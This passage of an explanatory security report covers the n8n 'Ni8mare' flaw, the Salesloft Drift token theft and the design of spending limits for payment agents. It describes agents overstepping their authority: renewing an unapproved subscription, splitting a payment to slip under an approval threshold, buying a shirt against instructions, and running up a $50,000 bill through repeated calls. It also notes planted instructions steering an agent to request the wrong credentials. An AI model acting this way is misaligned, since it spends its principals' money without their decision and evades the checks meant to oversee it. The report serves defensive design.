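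Attias lists cloud storage, Salesforce data, payment processors, customer databases and build pipelines among the systems that n8n servers connect to. If a company with 10,000 employees runs a single n8n server for everyone, one break-in could give an attacker access to all of them. Cyera sells data security, so it may have a commercial interest in stressing the risk, but the list is consistent with what n8n advertises.

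Cyera reported the flaw on 9 November 2025, and n8n released a fix on 18 November, in version 1.121.0. Neither company disclosed the flaw until 7 January 2026, 50 days after the fix. n8n (2026) says in its advisory that it waited to give customers time to update and to reduce the risk of widespread attacks.

The delay left people who ran their own servers with no particular reason to install the November update quickly. Once the flaw was public, they had almost no time left, because an independent researcher published a working exploit the same day, according to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026). n8n could have called the update urgent without giving details, but its code is public, so attackers might have compared the old and new versions and found the flaw themselves.

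### Why estimates of exposed servers differ

Estimates of the number of exposed servers range from about 26,000 to over 100,000. The lowest comes from Censys, a company that scans the internet for vulnerable systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports two counts by Shadowserver, a foundation that does similar scans. *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026), written for the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, gives a figure for all visible n8n servers.

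| Source | What the figure covers | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Attias | Affected servers, with no method given | 100,000 |
| Shadowserver, first count | Vulnerable servers, out of more than 230,000 | over 105,000 |
| Shadowserver, later count | Vulnerable servers | about 59,500 |
| Censys | Servers identified as running a version before 1.121.0 | 26,512 |
| King | Visible n8n servers of any version | over 70,000 |

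Updates probably explain some of the fall in Shadowserver's count, but they are a less likely explanation for the low Censys figure. eSecurity Planet's *103K n8n Automation Instances at Risk From RCE Flaw* reports that Censys had found 103,476 potentially vulnerable servers for an earlier flaw that affected nearly the same versions. If three-quarters of those servers had since been updated, Shadowserver should not still have found 105,000 in January. Censys more likely used a stricter test the second time, perhaps leaving out servers whose version it could not read.

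None of these counts measures how many servers an attacker could have exploited, because running an old version was only one of the conditions. According to n8n, the server also needed an active workflow that began with a form and ended by returning a file. An outsider had to be able to open the form, so requiring a login would have kept strangers out.

King says any n8n form could be vulnerable, but the attacker also needed some way to get the file's contents back. That fits the evidence better than n8n's account of the conditions, since Cyera's researchers retrieved the files through a chatbot instead of the form.

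King found n8n's chat component on only 76 of the visible servers. That count excludes servers that could return a file in another way, and King acknowledges that the search terms were not exhaustive. Still, none of Horizon3.ai's customers had an exploitable setup, even those running old versions, and the number of exploitable servers was probably far below even Censys's 26,512. The score of 10.0 describes the possible damage on a server that meets every condition and does not reflect how rare such servers are.

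### Attacks on n8n in 2026

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft through Ni8mare. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026), listed no exploitation as of 8 January, and Cybersecurity Dive reported none when it covered the server counts.

Attackers did use a different n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613, which let any logged-in user run commands on the server. In *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform*, Lefton (2026) reports that the internet company Akamai saw attempts against its decoy servers in mid-January. The attempts came from a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and were meant to add n8n servers to it. Botnets of this type usually target routers and cameras, which seldom hold a company's keys.

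In March the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first n8n flaw listed there. Federal agencies had two weeks to install the fix. The Hacker News (2026) notes that there were no details of how attackers were using the flaw, so it is unclear whether they took any stored credentials.

Requiring an account offered limited protection. Intel 471, a threat-intelligence company, points out that an attacker could get one by using open registration, guessing a password or exploiting Ni8mare first. Rapid7 lists three more flaws that a logged-in attacker could have combined with Ni8mare in the same way.

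Version 1.121.0 fixed Ni8mare but still contained CVE-2025-68613, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68613*, the US government's record of the flaw. A company that installed that version would have fixed the flaw in the headlines but not the one attackers were using. King's advice that Ni8mare "likely doesn't warrant going to the top of your priority list" was reasonable for Ni8mare alone, but less so for a server that also had the second flaw.

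Attackers also targeted the stored credentials through add-ons. In January, Raj and Plate found malicious packages for n8n on npm, the same registry that distributes Cline's program. One posed as a connection to Google Ads and prompted the user for credentials. n8n encrypted and stored them correctly, but when the workflow ran, it decrypted them and passed them to the add-on, which sent them to the attacker. Add-ons run with the same access as n8n itself, without a sandbox.

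The most popular of these packages had about 3,500 downloads a week, but Raj and Plate do not report the number of victims. In July, OSV catalogued another malicious add-on, published as a barcode generator. Keeping n8n up to date would not have stopped these attacks, because the user installs the attacker's code.

*n8n n8n* (Torres, 2026) reports that in December VulnCheck, a vulnerability-intelligence company, listed a newer n8n login flaw as exploited. The flaw affects only servers with an optional login feature switched on, and CISA has not confirmed the attacks.

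Attackers have also targeted similar products. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) covers attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. Arghire (2026) reports in *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks* that attackers tried in November to install malware through a critical flaw in the workflow tool Node-RED.

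### Stolen tokens in use: Salesloft Drift, August 2025

The n8n reports show what an attacker could do with a store of credentials. Somebody did this in the theft from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases using tokens that let it in without a password.

Google's threat-intelligence group found that, from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce databases (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

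The attackers then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and keys to the cloud services AWS and Snowflake. Google believes this was their main purpose. The records they had queried included support cases, where people sometimes paste passwords or keys. A token for one database could therefore give them access to systems that nobody had connected to Drift.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company that had connected Drift to five services had to replace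 the credentials for all five and check each for intruders, even if the attackers had used only one.

The attackers used the tokens directly, so the model had no part in the theft. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", which could suggest that somebody tricked the chatbot, but Google describes no such trick. Salesforce's core software was not at fault, because it received valid tokens from an approved application. The attack was separate from ForcedLeak.

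Larsen and colleagues do not explain how the attackers got the tokens out of Drift. The later stages are well documented because the underlying logs survived, even though the attackers deleted records of their queries.

### Is one store of keys worse than many?

The case for companies spreading their credentials out is weaker than it looks. Suppose a company keeps ten keys in ten separate places, each with an independent 1% chance of a break-in during a year. The chance of losing at least one key is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If all ten are in one place that is equally well protected, the chance falls to 1%, but a break-in exposes all ten. The average loss is a tenth of a key per year either way.

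A single store is also easier to monitor and update. An administrator can find every key that needs replacing, whereas keys scattered through project files are easy to forget.

However, an n8n server is often easier to attack than a store built only for keys, because it may accept forms and messages from the public and run add-ons written by strangers. Losing several keys together can also be worse than losing them separately, because an intruder with access to both the supplier records and the payment system could change a supplier's bank details and then pay a false invoice. When the store belongs to a software vendor such as Salesloft, one break-in can affect hundreds of companies in the same week.

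A company can keep the benefits of a central key store by separating it from the parts that strangers can reach. For example, it could run public forms on one n8n server and finance workflows on another, so that a flaw in a form exposes no payment keys. Attias advises requiring a login for every form and keeping servers off the public internet unless necessary. Raj and Plate recommend separate service accounts with as few privileges as possible, which limits what a stolen key can access.

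### Short-lived, task-limited credentials

A more thorough remedy is to store fewer usable keys. Most credentials on an automation server are standing credentials. With short-lived credentials, the server instead proves its identity to an issuing service at the start of each job and receives a credential that expires within minutes. A credential that is also task-limited permits only what that job requires. For instance, the complaint workflow might get permission to read one customer's record for three minutes. Cline's trusted publishing works on a similar principle.

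Suppose a server connects to 40 services and uses each once an hour, with a credential that lasts three minutes. On average, two credentials are valid at any moment (40 × 3/60), so an attacker who copies the server's files once would get about two working credentials instead of 40. But an attacker who stays on the server for an hour could collect all 40 as the jobs run, or request new ones in the server's name.

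Short-lived credentials would therefore have helped most against the first stage of Ni8mare, in which an outsider reads files. They would have helped much less once the attacker had logged in as administrator and taken control of the server. Narrow permissions still limit the damage at that stage if the issuing service refuses requests beyond the server's normal jobs.

Short-lived credentials would have made little difference while the malicious Google Ads add-on was installed, because it could have collected a new one every time the workflow ran. Once somebody removed the add-on, the attacker would have lost access within minutes. Credentials that could read advertising reports but not change campaigns would have protected the company's budget throughout.

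Many connections between services already use tokens that expire, but an expiry time is of little use if the means of renewing the token is stored alongside it. OAuth, the standard that Drift's connections used, typically provides a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token that obtains new ones. A thief who gets both can keep renewing their access. The add-on that Raj and Plate analysed collected refresh tokens for this reason, and The Hacker News reports that the Drift attackers stole them too.

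If the attackers had stolen only tokens that expired within an hour, they would have had to return to Drift repeatedly to keep exporting data for ten days, which would have given Salesloft more chances to notice them. Short-lived tokens would not have prevented the theft altogether, because an attacker can copy many records in an hour.

Limiting the agent to the data and actions its tasks required would probably have made a larger difference. A sales chat agent may need to add a new lead or check whether a visitor is already a customer. It seldom needs thousands of support cases, yet one of the queries Google published could return up to 10,000 at once. Salesforce could also have accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers. This would have blocked the requests sent through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Google's list of the attackers' addresses includes many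 Tor exit points.

Google told affected companies to replace the exposed credentials, set time limits on Salesforce sessions and tighten their access controls. Companies can do the first two immediately, but they can limit credentials to specific tasks only if the connected service allows it, and some services offer only long-lived keys with broad permissions.

They are also harder to set up for an agent than for a fixed workflow. The designer of a fixed workflow knows which steps will run and can list the permissions in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. If it can obtain any credential it requests, a planted instruction can make it request the wrong one. A company can avoid this by tying permissions to the trigger instead of the model's request. A run that starts from a public form could then access only the record of the customer who submitted it, whatever the model later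 requests.

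## Agents that make payments through APIs

An API-driven agent runs inside a program that a company has written itself. The program sends a task to a model through the provider's API, gets back a tool call, and carries it out by calling another service, such as a bank. This program is the agent's harness, and it contains only the checks its developers wrote. With a product like Claude Code, the vendor supplies the harness, including permission settings and a screen where the user can watch the agent work.

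Suppose a company uses such an agent to pay its suppliers. The program starts on a schedule at six each morning and sends the model a new invoice, the matching purchase order and a description of the payment tool. The model returns a request to pay a supplier a specific amount. The program adds the company's key and passes the request to a payment service, which moves the money. Then the program starts on the next invoice. A log may record every step, but nobody sees the payment happen, and the first person to notice a mistake may be an accountant checking the books at the end of the month.

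Payments make a good case study because the harm can be measured in money and is often hard to undo. A cardholder can dispute a charge. A bank can try to recall a transfer, but the recall may fail if the recipient has already moved the money. After a cryptocurrency transfer is complete, the sender normally gets the money back only if the recipient returns it.

### Public tools that can move money

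Stein's study of public MCP tools includes a separate count of those that can make payments. The count was a trial for the UK's financial authorities, part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. A language model classified the MCP servers by whether they offered payment tools and how autonomously an agent could use them. Six human checkers agreed with its classifications 83% of the time.

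Stein counted 47 servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, when they made up about 8% of all the servers in the collection. Their number doubled about every two and a half months. The total number of public tools grew about as fast, so developers do not seem to have favoured payments in particular.

Some of these tools, such as one for the exchange Coinbase, send cryptocurrency, and others place trades. Stein found a trend towards tools that let agents pay in cryptocurrency directly. The trend concerns regulators because such payments get less oversight and are harder to reverse.

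To rate the stakes, Stein matched each action tool to an occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET scores occupations from 0 to 100 using workers' answers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein counted scores above 75 as high stakes. High-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the general pattern across occupations would predict, although that pattern explains only about 3% of the variation. The rating also applies to the occupation rather than the tool, so a tool that can send $5 gets the same score as one that can send $5 million if both match the same occupation.

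A download shows that somebody installed a server, but it doesn't prove that money moved. The headline of OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026) suggests that agents do spend real money, but that total doesn't show how many payments went wrong. Stein suggests that authorities should track agents' share of all transactions and whether agents tend to act at the same time. The second measure matters because many agents run on the same few models. If they all withdrew deposits at once, they could cause something like a bank run, though Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far.

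### A renewal that nobody authorised

In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent tries to renew a lapsing document-signing subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. This shows how a payment can pass every technical check and still be wrong. OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would each handle the same job.

An employee, conventional software and an AI agent can all pay an approved invoice. When a renewal comes up, the employee recognises it as a new commitment and asks someone with the authority to decide. The software stops because a renewal doesn't match any of its rules. The agent may infer that renewing supports its task and attempt the payment.

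No component checks whether anyone at the company decided to renew. The company's program accepts the model's request because it is in the right format, and the payment system accepts it because the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. The supplier accepts the money because it came from a customer's account.

A spending limit is a poor substitute for that decision because it applies to the payment rather than the total commitment. For example, if the subscription costs $400 a month and renews for three years, the payment system checks only $400 against the limit, although the company has agreed to pay $14,400.

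OpenAI's answer is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for anything beyond it. The payment system could, for example, reject any request that does not cite an invoice matched to an approved purchase order. Routine invoices would still go through without human review, while the renewal, which has no purchase order, would go to a manager. The manager may well approve it, since the company presumably needs the software. If the agent asks a week before the subscription lapses, waiting for approval should cause almost no disruption.

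Task-limited credentials can enforce the same boundary. A credential issued to pay one invoice could not authorize payment for a renewal, whatever justification the model generated.

### Limits per payment and per day

Companies often start with a limit on each payment. Suppose an agent may pay up to $500 at a time, with no daily limit. If it makes 200 wrong payments, the company can lose up to $100,000, even though each payment is within the limit. A daily cap of $2,000 would limit the loss to $2,000 a day.

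More generally, if an agent makes n wrong payments over d days, with a limit of L per payment and a cap of C per day, the loss is at most the smaller of

n × L and d × C.

A daily cap of $2,000 limits an agent's losses no matter how many payments it makes, but the losses can continue each day until the company notices the problem. Over a three-day weekend, the agent could lose $6,000. Ten agents with the same cap could lose $20,000 in a day, so the company also needs a cap on the account they share.

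The cap has to hold when several copies of the agent run at once. Suppose they have spent $1,500 of the $2,000 daily cap and three copies each try to pay $500. If each checks the total before any of them has recorded its payment, all three checks show $500 left, the payments go ahead, and the day's total reaches $3,000. To prevent this, the payment system must check the total and reserve the money in a single step.

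A low daily cap also doesn't suit a company that pays $30,000 of genuine invoices a day, and a cap high enough to cover them gives much less protection. The company could instead cap payments to each supplier based on what that supplier usually charges, with a very low cap for suppliers it has never paid before. Any cap can also block legitimate payments. If an agent wastes the day's allowance by nine in the morning, the remaining suppliers go unpaid until somebody steps in.

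An agent can get around an approval threshold by splitting a payment. If a person must approve payments over $500, the agent can pay an $1,800 invoice in four payments of $450. It might do this because it followed a hidden instruction, or because the full payment failed and smaller ones went through. The threshold should apply to the total for an invoice or a supplier. It should also be high enough that few payments need approval, because people who see many requests tend to approve nearly all of them. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect and its destination as well as the name of the service. For a payment, that means the amount, the recipient's account and the purchase order.

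None of these limits verifies that the money is going to the right place. An invoice comes from outside the company, so it is untrusted content. A fraudster can copy a real invoice and change the account number without hiding any instructions in it. A list of approved suppliers helps only if it specifies each supplier's account number and the agent cannot edit the list.

If something goes wrong, switching off the agent may not be enough. OpenAI points out that ending a task might not cancel a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Somebody also has to check for payments waiting to go out.

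### Lobstar Wilde, February 2026

The best-documented case of an agent misdirecting money comes from an experiment rather than a company's accounts department. On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee and former head of AI at Cline, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana (SOL) and told it to turn that into $1 million. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent ran on OpenClaw and had its own X account. Strangers soon created a coin named after it and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began tipping people who asked it for help, usually with small amounts of the coin.

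A user on X then asked for 4 SOL, saying an uncle needed treatment for tetanus caught from a lobster. The agent meant to send coins worth a little over $300, but it sent all it had of that coin, about 53 million, with a market value of around $441,000.

According to Pash, a tool's name was longer than the system allowed, and the resulting error crashed the session before the agent could save what it knew. When Pash restarted it, the agent still had its personality and long-term notes, which were in files, but not the conversation in which it had learned of its large holding. It bought a small amount of the coin to give away, checked its balance, mistook the full 52 million for the new purchase, and sent it all.

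Others suspected a decimal error. ChainCatcher reports that 4 SOL was worth about 52,439 coins and that the agent sent 52,439,283, a thousand times as many. A decimal error fits the facts less well because the agent sent its entire balance, and an error would have produced exactly that number only by chance. The 52,439 figure may just be the amount sent divided by a thousand. Pash's account explains why the agent sent everything, although it comes from the person who built the agent.

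The public record of transactions confirms the transfer, but the size of the loss is debatable. ForkLog valued the same coins at about $250,000. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. That price is a better guide to what the coins were worth in a quick sale. Pash had not paid for them either, and by the end of the weekend trading fees and publicity had reportedly raised the value of the agent's wallet above $300,000. Some traders wondered whether the incident was a stunt.

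Whatever the motive, no software outside the model limited the transfer. Pash had written that developers should shape an agent's personality and motivations and avoid telling it what not to do. A wallet limit of a few hundred dollars per transfer would have stopped the payment without any change to the personality. Keeping the large holding in a second wallet that the agent could not use would also have stopped it. The agent checked its balance before paying, but the balance did not show how much of it the agent had just bought. Ordinary code could have read that amount from the purchase record.

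### A $50,000 bill made of small charges

An agent can also spend money without a payment tool, because many of the services it calls charge for each request. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the $50,000 case in detail.

Two accounts describe an incident at an unnamed global financial services provider. Its agent looked for errors in the accounting ledger and could read and change the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction instead of stopping. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions, without any attacker being involved.

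The calls cost a little over $3 each on average, so a limit of $500 per payment would not have blocked any of them. A $500 cap on the agent's total spending would have stopped it after about 150 calls, in less than a minute if the calls were evenly spaced.

A spending cap has to stop the agent, because a warning may come too late. For agents that rent cloud computers, InfoQ (2026) explains that alerts on the creation of new machines let teams catch a runaway agent as it acts, while alerts on spending reach them only when the bill arrives. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own cloud account, with a policy that blocks expensive types of machine, so that the agent's request fails before it incurs a charge.

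### What card networks and banks check

Visa and Mastercard are making tokens the control point for purchases by AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026). A token is a substitute for the card number that the network can restrict or cancel without replacing the card. It can help establish that an agent is allowed to use the card, but not whether the cardholder wanted a particular purchase.

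Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. It has a valid access token from an authorisation the user gave weeks earlier, so the shop completes the sale. The agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, but neither the shop nor the payment service can see it. Each company's records may be accurate, yet none of them connects the charge to the task.

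Card payments do not routinely carry that instruction today. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is working on a framework that would let the parties to a payment see what the consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the networks are also setting rules for payments between businesses. These payments are closer to the invoice agent's work.

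Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further than a token by recording the limits a user approved and the information each participant received, which can help settle a dispute. It does not specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence. Luitel argues that purchases should be checked before the sale. In Luitel's design, the agent's provider turns the user's request into precise limits, the user approves them, and the provider signs the result so that others can detect any change. The shop compares each purchase with the signed limits at checkout. In the shirt example, the limits would include "no purchase", and the sale would fail even though the token was valid. If the agent handed part of the job to another agent, the same limits would apply.

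Banks are finding agents in customers' accounts that seem to do more than the customers asked, according to TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue*, an October 2026 opinion piece based on an Axios report. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley are taking steps to protect customers, though there is no confirmed wave of agents emptying savings accounts. A bank can check that the login is valid and the transfer is within the account's limits, but it usually cannot see what the customer asked the agent to do.

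A bank that runs its own agents can control both the agent and the API it uses. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase lists practices that include making agents' actions traceable, constraining what they do, and defining each agent's identity. These practices can help a bank identify which agent acted and limit what it does, but someone still has to set limits that fit the task.

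US rules do not yet fill the gap. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill does not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's and the payment service's records. NIST's draft plan from February starts with agents inside organisations and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later.

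In most of these systems, software checks identity and limits, and a person checks intent, if anyone does. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that many shoppers still want to make the final click themselves. That click is a reasonable check for a purchase on a phone, but an invoice agent that runs at six in the morning has no screen where a person could confirm the payment.

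Even Luitel's design would check intent only indirectly, by comparing a purchase with limits written in advance. If a company's approved limits allowed only invoices that match a purchase order, the subscription renewal would fail. If they allowed payments of up to $500 to each supplier, it would go through, with a valid signature and a complete record. A company has an advantage over a shopper because its purchase orders and contracts already record what it has agreed to buy. The payment system can check a request against those records without relying on the model to determine what the company wanted.
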